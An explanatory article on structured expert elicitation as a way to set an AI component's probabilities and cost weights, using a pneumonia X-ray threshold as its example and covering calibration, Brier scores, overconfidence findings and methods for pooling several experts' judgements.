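# Structured Expert Elicitation as a Way of Specifying What an AI System Should Do

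## Two ways to set a system's parameters

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for getting numbers, rankings or written criteria from people who know a field, using a fixed procedure and recording each step. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, distinguish it from asking one expert for a best guess and from consulting colleagues informally. In the full procedure, the analyst defines the questions, writes and pilots a protocol, trains the experts in probability, interviews them, gives them feedback and documents the results. The numbers usually go into an economic or decision model, but they can also go into an AI system and help determine what it does.

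A parameter is a number inside a system that helps determine its behaviour, such as a probability, a weight or a threshold. A large language model has billions of parameters, while a small diagnostic tool may have a handful. In 2013, van Vugt and colleagues published a model with seven parameters for diagnosing pneumonia in patients with a cough. *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models* (Ebell, Merenstein and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full. The model computes a score Y that starts at −3.984 and increases by 1.404 for crackles in the lungs, 0.980 for a temperature above 37.8 °C, 0.961 for a fast pulse, 0.698 for the absence of a runny nose, 0.596 for diminished breath sounds and 0.446 for breathlessness. The probability of pneumonia is then 1 / (1 + e^−Y), which is about 1.8% for a patient with none of these signs, about 7% for one with crackles alone and about 17%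 for one with crackles and a fever. Changing the 1.404 would change which patients the model identifies as likely cases.

These seven are learned parameters. The researchers fitted them to the records of 2,820 European outpatients, 140 of whom had pneumonia on a chest X-ray. They could instead have asked lung specialists how often a coughing patient with crackles and a fever has pneumonia, and derived the parameters from the answers. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which experts bring tacit knowledge but their judgments take mental effort and are subjective, while fitting gives objective parameters but needs a large, representative data set.

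Calling fitted parameters "objective" is a slight overstatement, because they depend on which patients someone chose. Groeneveld and colleagues fitted a rival pneumonia model to patients whose doctors had already ordered an X-ray because they suspected pneumonia, and 12% of these patients had it. Of those to whom the model gave a risk above 20%, 31% had pneumonia. Ebell and colleagues then applied the model to 718 American outpatients, of whom only 4% had pneumonia. In this group, 5 of the 66 patients with a predicted risk above 20% had it (7.6%).

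Most systems mix the two ways. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) reports counts from two reviews of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Of 69 networks for environmental risk, 41 combined expert judgement with data and 18 used expert judgement without any learning from data. Of 44 networks for ecosystem services, 23 combined the two, 13 relied on experts and 8 on data alone. One common method turns the expert's judgement into a prior, which is a probability distribution for the parameter before the data at hand are considered. In the simplest case, the prior is equivalent to adding imaginary patients to the records. If an expert's judgement counts as 20 patients with 2 cases of pneumonia, and the clinic's records hold 80 real patients with 4 cases,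 the combined estimate is 6 in 100. The expert's judgement has less influence on the estimate as the clinic adds more records.

### Facts and values in one rule

How likely a patient is to have pneumonia is a question of fact, with an answer whether or not anybody knows it. But how much worse it is to miss a case than to order a needless X-ray is a question of value, so the answer depends on what someone wants. Colson and Cooke mention in a footnote that experts can supply preferences as well as quantities, and then leave preferences aside. A builder of AI systems can't leave them aside, because a system's intended behaviour depends on both facts and values.

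Take a component, meaning a part of a larger AI system with a task of its own, that decides whether to order a chest X-ray. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle for machine learning: pick the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities for the case at hand. Write p for the probability of pneumonia, c_false for the cost of a needless X-ray and c_missed for the cost of a missed case. Ordering the X-ray wastes c_false if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_false. Not ordering it has an expected cost of p × c_missed. The component should order the X-ray when the first quantity is smaller than the second:

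(1 − p) × c_false < p × c_missed

A line of algebra turns this into a threshold on the probability:

p > c_false / (c_false + c_missed)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same derivation. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. With a cost of 1 for the needless X-ray and 9 for the missed case, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Under van Vugt's model, the patient with crackles alone (7%) goes home and the patient with crackles and a fever (17%) gets an X-ray. With equal costs, the threshold would be 0.5 and neither patient would get an X-ray.

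The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer someone's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. The simple rule has two options and assumes that the X-ray gives a definitive answer, but a doctor can also treat immediately without an X-ray. Ebell and colleagues therefore use two thresholds from earlier research, a test threshold of 10% and a treatment threshold of 40%.

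A threshold like 0.1 is a small specification, an explicit statement of what a system should do. Specifications can also be written as rules or prose. A decision based on the threshold can be wrong because the probability is wrong or because the costs are. Suppose a patient's true risk is 15%. If the component computes 7%, it doesn't order an X-ray. If it correctly computes 15%, but somebody entered the cost of a missed case as 4 when the clinic meant 9, the threshold rises to 0.2 and the component still doesn't order an X-ray.

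An analyst can use outcomes to detect only the first of them. The analyst can X-ray all the patients to whom the component gave a 7% chance of pneumonia and find that 15% have it, but X-rays can't establish whether a missed case should count 4 or 9. Vickers and colleagues describe the same gap in their example, a data set of 740 men with blood markers and biopsy results. A statistician could compute the markers' accuracy directly from the data, but a decision analyst would have to look elsewhere for the harms of a biopsy and of a missed cancer.

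Evidence bears on parts of the cost, since the radiation dose, the price of the X-ray and the extra days in hospital after a late diagnosis are matters of fact. But the 9 is the number of needless X-rays that one such delay is worth, which is not a matter of fact.

Colson and Cooke note that validating a judgement could mean checking that the stated answer reflects what the expert believes, or checking that the belief reflects reality. They cite O'Hagan and colleagues for the point that nobody can measure the first, because elicitation is the only access to the belief. The second check is possible for a probability but not for a value weight, a number for how much one aim counts against another. For a value weight, the only question is whether the number expresses what the person wants. So experts' record with probabilities, good or bad, doesn't transfer to their value weights.

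In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) adapt a formal group procedure to elicit one such number, the action threshold. They define it as the lowest probability of disease at which a physician would consider acting. They tried this approach because few existing methods gave satisfactory results or caught on in practice.

### Calibration and the Brier score

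Checking a probability against outcomes needs many cases. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not thereby wrong. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, use this example to explain calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. For a component that outputs a probability s, the condition is

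P(event happens | stated probability = s) = s

for every value of s. In practice an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. In the bin from 40 to 49%, rain fell after 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%, so those forecasts ran slightly low, though 15 days is not many to go on.

The X-ray rule depends on calibration. If the component's 0.1 means one case in ten, the clinic can compute the right threshold from its costs and recompute it whenever the costs change. Otherwise, the formula gives the wrong threshold. An analyst can then search for a better one by trial on past cases, but has to repeat the search each time the costs change.

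The Brier score rates the forecasts with one number: the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. (Brier's own version, from 1950, adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes and so comes to twice as much. Silva Filho and colleagues keep that version but note that the halved form is now common.)

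The score rewards honesty. Suppose it rains on 80% of such days. A forecaster who states 0.8 averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while stating 0.9 or 0.7 gives a worse average of 0.17. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. This matters for elicitation because an expert who knows the rule gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

Calibration alone is a weak test. A component that gives every one of Ebell's 718 patients a 4% risk is calibrated, since 29 of them, or 4%, had pneumonia. But it is useless, because 4% is below the 10% threshold for ordering an X-ray, so it never orders one and misses all 29. Its Brier score is about 0.04, which looks far better than the rain forecaster's 0.16, but only because pneumonia is rare. Brier scores can be compared on the same cases, but hardly at all across different problems. The score does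 reflect the component's defect. It can be split into one part for poor calibration and another for giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently, and almost all of this component's score comes from the second part.

### Where elicitation came from

The methods have several roots. *We're only in it for the knowledge* names Delphi as one of the first formal methods. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates and reasons over several rounds, see what the others wrote, and may revise. Decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s, combined elicited probabilities with elicited values, much as the X-ray rule does. Colson and Cooke trace the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement to reactor safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented its elicitation process and opened it to scientific review. The experts differed widely, which raised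 the problem of whom to believe. In artificial intelligence, engineers wrote the rules for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, had rules with numerical degrees of certainty that came from physicians.

Machine learning from data later displaced most of that work, with good reason where data are plentiful. Colson and Cooke say expert judgement is unnecessary when there is enough historical data and agreement on how to turn it into predictions. Their model example of a question for experts is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which is measurable in principle but not in practice. They also relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

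People who build or assess AI systems return to experts for two reasons, the first of which is missing data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires estimates of how much language models increase the number of cyberattacks or the size of a ransom. It uses expert elicitation to link a model's measured capabilities to these parameters, following a precedent from the nuclear industry. Colson and Cooke's warning about human behaviour makes this a hard case, because the parameters depend on what attackers do.

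A second problem is that data may record what was done rather than what was wanted. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this label bias. Courts want to predict who will commit a crime but have records of who was arrested, and health planners want to predict who needs care but have records of what care cost. Giving a model more information can then make it worse at predicting the outcome of interest. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one comes from a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the district therefore predicts arrests better but, if the district itself has little to do with offending, predicts crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 real felony arrests, but they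 had to simulate the offending because nobody observes it directly.

Fitting parameters to arrest records can miss the intended target because some crime goes unrecorded, but experts can't observe that crime directly either. Elicitation can state the assumption about how arrests relate to crime, along with who made it and why, so that others can dispute it.

Structured expert elicitation can be slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites nuclear studies in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants worried about the cost and about the shortage of people who understand both AI development and the fields at risk. It is also unclear which procedure to use. In health care, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost all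 of the available choices of method had little empirical evidence to support them.

In return, elicitation mainly offers a record. *Scalable Delphi* calls its product a "structured, auditable record of expert judgment", which would let an outsider trace a parameter to its source and the reasons for it. The 1.404 for crackles also has a source, in data from 2,820 patients, but no person judged that it should be 1.404. The case for elicited parameters depends on whether this difference makes elicitation a more auditable way to get from human intent to system behaviour, and on how much accuracy it loses.

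## Eliciting a probability from one expert

To elicit a probability, an analyst asks one expert a question, such as how often a coughing patient with crackles in the lungs has pneumonia. The simplest way to get an answer is to use a printed line with marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The expert puts a cross on the line and the analyst measures its distance from zero. Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, point out that it is hard to mark fine distinctions this way, especially near the ends. A cross at 1% looks much like a cross at 0.1%, although 1% means ten times as many cases.

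Some experts would rather express probabilities in words than in numbers. Witteman and Renooij asked people which expressions they normally use for probabilities, and had other people rank and compare the seven that came up. They then put the seven next to the numbers on one scale: "impossible" (0%), "improbable" (15%), "uncertain" (25%), "fifty-fifty" (50%), "expected" (75%), "probable" (85%) and "certain" (100%). Experts can mark any point on the scale, so "improbable" doesn't have to mean exactly 15%. Two specialists who used the scale for a cancer network, at a rate of 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, took "improbable" to mean something rarer and put their marks lower.

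To test the scale, Witteman and Renooij gave 107 students eight problems whose answers could be calculated, but not in the time allowed. About half of the students used the scale with words and numbers, and the rest used numbers only. The two scales did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the students who saw the words were more certain of their answers, which is slightly worrying. Both groups were far off on some problems. For example, the chance that at least two people in a group of 20 share a birthday is 41%, but the average answers ranged from 16 to 26%.

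Expressing a probability only in words loses information. In *Value of precision*, Mellers, Tetlock, Zeckhauser and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to categories as coarse as the usual verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

An analyst can also infer a probability from choices. In the gamble method, the expert chooses between two lotteries with the same prize. One pays if the next patient with crackles has pneumonia, and the other pays if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. Suppose the urn starts with 5 red balls and the expert prefers to bet on the patient. The analyst replaces other balls with red ones until the expert has no preference. If that happens at 12 red balls, the expert's probability is 12%. A probability wheel works the same way, but the analyst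 resizes a red sector on a spinner.

Analysts hope that choices involving gambles will give less biased answers than direct questions. But the specialists in Witteman and Renooij's study found the gambles difficult and slow, and disliked betting on their patients' health even hypothetically. Witteman and Renooij also cite earlier research in which the method hardly affected the probabilities, so for single probabilities an analyst can reasonably pick the fastest one.

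### From three quantiles to a distribution

Often the parameter is an unknown quantity, such as the share of a clinic's coughing patients who have pneumonia. A single number can't show how unsure the expert is. In the format that Colson and Cooke describe, the expert states three quantiles. Suppose a lung specialist answers 2%, 9% and 23%. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true share is below 2%, a 50% chance that it is below 9%, and a 95% chance that it is below 23%, so her 90% range is 2% to 23%.

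The analyst still has to fill in the rest of the distribution. The usual choice in Roger Cooke's method for scoring and combining experts, which he calls the classical model, is to add as little information as possible. The analyst takes the span of the experts' stated values and extends it by 10% at each end. With only this specialist, that gives a range from about 0 to 25%. Within it, the analyst spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles:

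- 5% between 0 and 2
- 45% between 2 and 9
- 45% between 9 and 23
- 5% between 23 and 25

Another option is to use a smooth curve, commonly a beta distribution when the quantity is a proportion. Its density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), where a and b are parameters. With a = 2 and b = 18, it puts 5.5% of the probability below 2%, 52% below 9% and 95.3% below 23%, so it nearly reproduces all three of the expert's answers. Its mean is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. This is the same expert whose judgement counted as 20 imaginary patients, 2 of them with pneumonia.

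The first specialist's judgement counted as 20 patients because of the width of her range. A more confident specialist might answer 7%, 10% and 14%. A beta distribution with a = 20 and b = 180 fits those answers, so this judgement counts as 200 patients with 20 cases. Combined with the clinic's records of 80 real patients and 4 cases, it gives 24 cases in 280 patients, or 8.6%, compared with 6% for the first specialist. If the second specialist is no better informed than the first, the extra confidence has moved the parameter further from the data for no good reason.

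The two ways of fitting also give different probabilities for values the expert never mentioned. For the first specialist, the even spread gives a 15% chance that the true share is above 20%, and the beta curve gives 8%. An analyst can read such probabilities back to the expert and ask which is closer to what they believe.

Experts can rate their own confidence in a range instead of fitting the range to a fixed percentage. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked four questions about each quantity: the lowest it could realistically be, the highest, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the range holds the true value. In the older three-point format, the analyst sets the confidence in advance, at 80% for example, and the expert has to find limits to match. The fourth question is meant to spare experts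 that task by letting them give a range that seems realistic and then rate it. Asking for the limits before the best guess is also supposed to stop them from settling on one number and adding a small margin on each side.

To compare experts, the analyst then converts their ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a range of 4 to 16%, with a best guess of 9% and 60% confidence. The simplest conversion to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 9 − 5 × 1.5 = 1.5%, and the upper limit becomes 9 + 7 × 1.5 = 19.5%. This linear scaling is the analyst's assumption, and the expert should see it.

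### How often the ranges miss

Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* circulated as an unpublished draft from 1969 and started most of the research on such ranges. Students in courses at Harvard Business School, who already knew the basics of decision analysis, each gave five quantiles for each of ten unknown quantities. Some gave the 1% and 99% quantiles as their extremes, so about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside, but 46% did. Other students gave the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside instead of the expected 0.2%. When students gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, 47% fell outside.

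The three figures are strikingly similar as well as large. Students who should have given much wider ranges than others seem to have given about the same ones, which supports letting experts choose the range and rate it afterwards. The middle of the distribution was also too narrow. In two later groups, only a third of the true values fell between the 25% and 75% quantiles before training, instead of half. Alpert and Raiffa tried fitting beta distributions to the middle quantiles and using the curve's extremes instead of the students' own, but this didn't help.

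Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the studies that followed. The misses in some of them show how much depends on the people and the task:

| People and task | Expected misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 31 people forecasting quantities such as consumer prices, with past data in front of them | 2% | 42% |
| 37 graduate students, 55 quantities | 2% | 47% |
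| Weather forecasters, next day's highest temperature (two studies) | 25% | 27% and 21% |
| Weather forecasters, temperature and rain up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% |

The people in the first row could have avoided all misses on 11 of their 14 questions by giving the lowest and highest past values as their limits. The graduate students' instructor had urged them to check that the middle part of each distribution held half of the probability. Most of those who checked narrowed that part, which made their calibration worse.

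Ranges that are too narrow matter most when a model has many of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues relay a criticism of the American reactor-safety study of the 1970s, which used 5% and 95% limits for failure rates at each level of its analysis. If every range is too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling out. They also cite von Winterfeldt and Edwards, who found that even fairly large errors in a probability make little difference in most real decisions, because the second-best option is often nearly as good as the best. The exceptions are decisions with very high stakes and those where the probability is close to a threshold.

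How students guess at unfamiliar quantities may be a poor guide to how professionals answer questions about their own field. Colson and Cooke's analysis of 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 is more relevant. Experts in these studies answered calibration questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the analyst knew or would soon know. Most of the studies had about ten. Each expert received a score for statistical accuracy, which is the p-value of the hypothesis that the expert's stated probabilities are right.

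In a simplified example, an expert gives ten 90% ranges. If they really are 90% ranges, about one should miss the true value. The chance of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. Three misses could therefore be bad luck, but five are unlikely to be.

Only 87 of 320 experts (27%) passed by scoring above 0.05. If all 320 had been well calibrated, about 304 would have passed. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Mild overconfidence can't explain most of the failures, because in the simplified version of the test, an expert whose 90% ranges hold the true value only 80% of the time would still pass about 88% of the time. About a fifth of the studies had no expert who passed, and about two thirds had at least two.

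### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce calibration curves for the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated probability differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points. For forecasts two periods further ahead, the average difference was 5 points.

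Weather forecasters hadn't always done so well. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 forecasts and overstated the chance of rain across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect a natural form of hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Such hedging would be a problem for a component that orders X-rays. If a physician raises the probability of pneumonia because a missed case would be terrible, and the clinic also weights a missed case nine times as heavily as a needless X-ray, the component counts the harm of a missed case twice.

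Physicians do overestimate many risks, whatever the reason. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 primary care practitioners, about half of them still in residency, a few short case descriptions. One was a 35-year-old smoker with a cough, a fever and weak breath sounds on one side. The median estimate of her chance of pneumonia was 80%, whereas the published evidence suggested 25 to 42%. After a negative chest X-ray it was 50%, against 10 to 19%. With a treatment threshold of 40%, the practitioners' number leads to treatment and the evidence doesn't, and in fact 73% of them said they would give antibiotics. (A panel of physicians chose the evidence, so the correct answers also involve some judgement.)

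The practitioners made better use of the X-ray than of the patient's history. Morgan and colleagues computed how much each practitioner changed the odds after a test result. After a negative X-ray, practitioners multiplied the odds of pneumonia by a median of about 0.3, which matches the evidence. Starting from 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, this gives 1.2 to 1, or 55%. Starting from 33%, it gives 13%. So most of the error came from the starting probability. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (reprinted in 2009), found that physicians seeing real outpatients also overestimated the probability of pneumonia but were sensitive to which symptoms were more informative.

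That suggests asking physicians how much a sign should change the odds, and taking the overall frequency of the disease from records. This won't work for every test. In Morgan and colleagues' breast cancer case, the typical practitioner didn't lower the odds at all after a negative mammogram, although the evidence supports dividing them by at least four.

Predictions about real patients show much the same pattern as predictions from artificial case descriptions. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients, most of whom the surgeons had examined in person. In five of the six studies that allowed the comparison, surgeons put the risk of death around an operation at 1.5 to 2.2 times the actual rate. The exception used written descriptions of only 30 cases.

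The surgeons were better at telling which patients were at higher risk. The usual measure is the C-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than one who survived. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and the surgeons scored between 0.70 and 0.90. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, intensive-care doctors also ranked patients fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. But when they estimated a patient's chance of survival at 60% or less, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher.

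An analyst who has some outcomes can correct a consistent error in an expert's probabilities, for instance by fitting a line to stated and observed frequencies. This can't improve how well the expert ranks cases by likelihood. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), nine neonatologists predicted which very small newborns would fail to grow properly. They often disagreed with one another and scored 0.51, barely better than guessing, so adjusting their probabilities would not make the predictions useful.

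A study by Jain, included in Yang and colleagues' review, also shows why the question has to state a time period. Surgeons gave one estimate of the risk of death for each of 5,099 patients, without being told what period it should cover, and the average was about 5%. Within 30 days 3% of the patients had died, within a year 7%, and within five years 19%. The estimates were therefore too high, somewhat too low or far too low, depending on which period the surgeons had in mind, and nobody can determine that afterwards.

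### Feedback and training

Weather forecasters learn the outcome the next day, and they make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year. Allan Murphy, who studied them for years, credited the Weather Bureau's good results to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to the forecasts being part of their real work. The skill seems to depend more on the task than on the person. When forecasters gave probabilities for less familiar quantities, such as the total rain over five days, 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

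Feedback alone doesn't guarantee improvement. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and learned the result each time. The expert's calibration improved only in the first few days. In a simulated factory, 32 graduate students made forecasts over 17 "days" without getting any better, though they did much better on events that were closer in time, missing 7% of the time one day ahead and 32% three days ahead. *Receiver operating characteristic analysis diagnostic skill* reports that among 56 paediatricians at different stages of training, those with more training gave better-calibrated probabilities for chest X-ray results, but there was no regular improvement for throat cultures.

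Deliberate training in calibration has a better record, though most gains are modest. Alpert and Raiffa showed their students the results of the first ten questions and told them firmly to spread their extreme values. Misses fell from 39 to 23% in two groups and from 21 to 9% in another, against a target of 2%. Schaefer and Borcherding had 22 students practise over four sessions with extensive feedback. When the students stated quantiles, misses fell from 39 to 12%. When they expressed their knowledge as an imaginary sample, like the 20 patients with 2 cases, half of the true values fell outside their ranges at first, but only 6% did by the last session. The study is small, but it suggests that an analyst who has time to train the expert could ask for the imaginary patients directly.

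Training can change confidence without adding knowledge. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, undergraduates judged from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. Those who received calibration training lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74%. Their accuracy stayed at 68%, so their overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6.

It isn't clear how well the effect of training carries over to other questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found modest transfer to several related tasks and none to two others. About a third of their subjects used probabilities well on some tasks before any training. The strongest evidence for training comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, gave some participants less than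 an hour of training, and over four years their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the controls'. The Brier score also depends on how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones, so better calibration may account for only part of the gain. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football. Under half an hour of training with the app's more challenging version reduced overconfidence modestly.

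An hour of training is short compared with the rest of an elicitation, so it is worth doing for a gain of this size. But it won't make a poorly calibrated expert as well calibrated as a weather forecaster.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the question

Some researchers doubt that people are as overconfident as the early experiments suggest, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experimenter who uses only a few questions may happen to pick ones that mislead most people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Alpert and Raiffa's data support this objection. Two of their ten questions were about the students themselves, and on these only 17% of the true values fell outside the extreme quantiles. The middle ranges held 58% of the true values, close to the 50% they should have held. *Aggregating multiple probability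 intervals to improve calibration* mentions a related doubt, that pooling answers to different questions could distort the measurement.

Colson and Cooke's experts answered questions from their own fields, so misleading trivia can't explain the results. Colson and Cooke advise against almanac questions because experts do no better on them than other people, and because the answers don't predict how an expert will do on the questions of interest. Professional calibration questions could still be unusually hard, since an analyst has to find ones that the experts can't answer from memory, but the questions an analyst needs answered are usually hard too.

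The other objection is that asking for a range creates much of the error. The best evidence in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review is an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards with 20 unknown quantities. When people stated quantiles, 34% of the true values fell outside their ranges, when only 2% should have. Others were given fixed values and stated probabilities, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the ranges implied by their answers. However, each group had only seven to nine students, and the fixed values may have revealed roughly where the answers lay. Murphy and Winkler found the opposite with weather forecasters. The five who chose the limits themselves were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width.

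In a later version of the same idea, the expert gives a probability for every part of the scale. For the pneumonia question, the analyst might list 0 to 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 20% and above 20%, and the specialist would assign a probability to each. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports better results from this format than from asking for 90% ranges. The advantage held with wider and narrower intervals, so it doesn't seem to depend on one way of dividing the scale. People who had used the format also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges.

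The confidence level requested also affects how well an expert's ranges are calibrated. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites an experiment by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. But Alpert and Raiffa's students made even their 50% ranges too narrow, so probably no level is reliable for every expert and topic.

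Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in three small studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. Overall, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident by 11.9 percentage points. Most earlier work found much greater overconfidence, but differences in the experts and quantities studied could explain some of the gap. In the two studies that compared it directly with the three-point format, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. The four-step question requires only one extra answer per quantity, so it is a sensible choice even on this evidence, but an analyst should still check the resulting ranges against calibration questions.

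## Combining several experts by averaging and discussion

One expert's answer to even a well-designed question reflects only that person's knowledge and errors, so analysts usually ask several experts. The developers of SHELF, a package of documents and software for running elicitations, recommend a group because it brings together the range of knowledge and opinion in a field. Huang, Broomell and Golman also explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that combining judgements cancels individual errors, because some experts guess too high and others too low. Errors that the experts share don't cancel. Most of the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study overestimated the risk of pneumonia, so the average of a panel of them would also be too high.

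An analyst can merge the answers with a formula, which statisticians call pooling, or have the experts discuss the question. Several procedures do both.

### Averaging probabilities and log-odds

Suppose two experts give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99 for the same event. Averaging them gives a pooled forecast of (0.60 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.795. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is never worse than the average of the experts' scores. If the event happens, the experts score 0.16 and 0.0001, an average of 0.080, while the pooled forecast scores 0.042. If it doesn't happen, the experts' scores average 0.670 and the pooled forecast scores 0.632. The improvement is 0.038 either way, which is the square of 0.195, the distance from each expert's forecast to the pooled one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the general proof. The better expert can beat the pooled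 forecast, but the analyst would have to know in advance which expert that was.

The geometric average uses odds, p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities. A probability of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Their geometric average is the square root of 1.5 × 99, about 12.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.92. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) and converting back gives the same result.

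The two averages differ so much here because 0.99 is close to certainty. If the second expert said 0.999, the arithmetic average would rise only to 0.80, but the log-odds average would rise to 0.97. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert has good reason to be nearly certain, and a drawback if the expert is overconfident. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the extreme case as a veto, because if one expert gives an event a probability of zero, the geometric average is zero whatever the others say.

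The choice of averaging formula can change a decision. Suppose one physician puts a patient's risk of pneumonia at 1%, another puts it at 25%, and the clinic orders an X-ray when the risk is above 10%. The patient would get an X-ray if the clinic used the arithmetic average, which is 13%, but not if it averaged the log-odds, which gives 5.5%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on what the numbers represent and how the experts' evidence is related. If one physician answered for a smoker and the other for a non-smoker, and the patient is equally likely to be either, the arithmetic average of 13% is exactly right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the same formula when two experts disagree and it is unclear which to trust. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* favors averaging log-odds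 when combining an AI system's repeated forecasts because this worked better in practice, although its proof covers only the arithmetic average. For a small panel whose calibration nobody has checked, the arithmetic average seems safer, since one overconfident expert can't dominate it as easily.

### Why averaging quantiles gives narrow ranges

When each expert gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile, an analyst can average each of the three across experts. This is easy because the analyst doesn't have to fill in the rest of each expert's distribution. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, lists the COVID-19 Forecast Hub among the users of this method.

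Suppose one lung specialist gives a 90% range of 2 to 6% for the share of a clinic's coughing patients who have pneumonia, and another gives 20 to 24%. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range of 11 to 15%, which both specialists consider very unlikely to contain the true share. Averaging the distributions instead gives each possible value the average of the two specialists' probabilities for it, and the 90% range becomes about 2 to 24%.

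Both methods give the same mean, but only the second range reflects the disagreement. The width of the averaged range is just the average of the experts' widths, however far apart the experts are. In terms of variance, the usual measure of spread:

- variance after averaging distributions = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means
- variance after averaging quantiles ≤ average of the experts' variances

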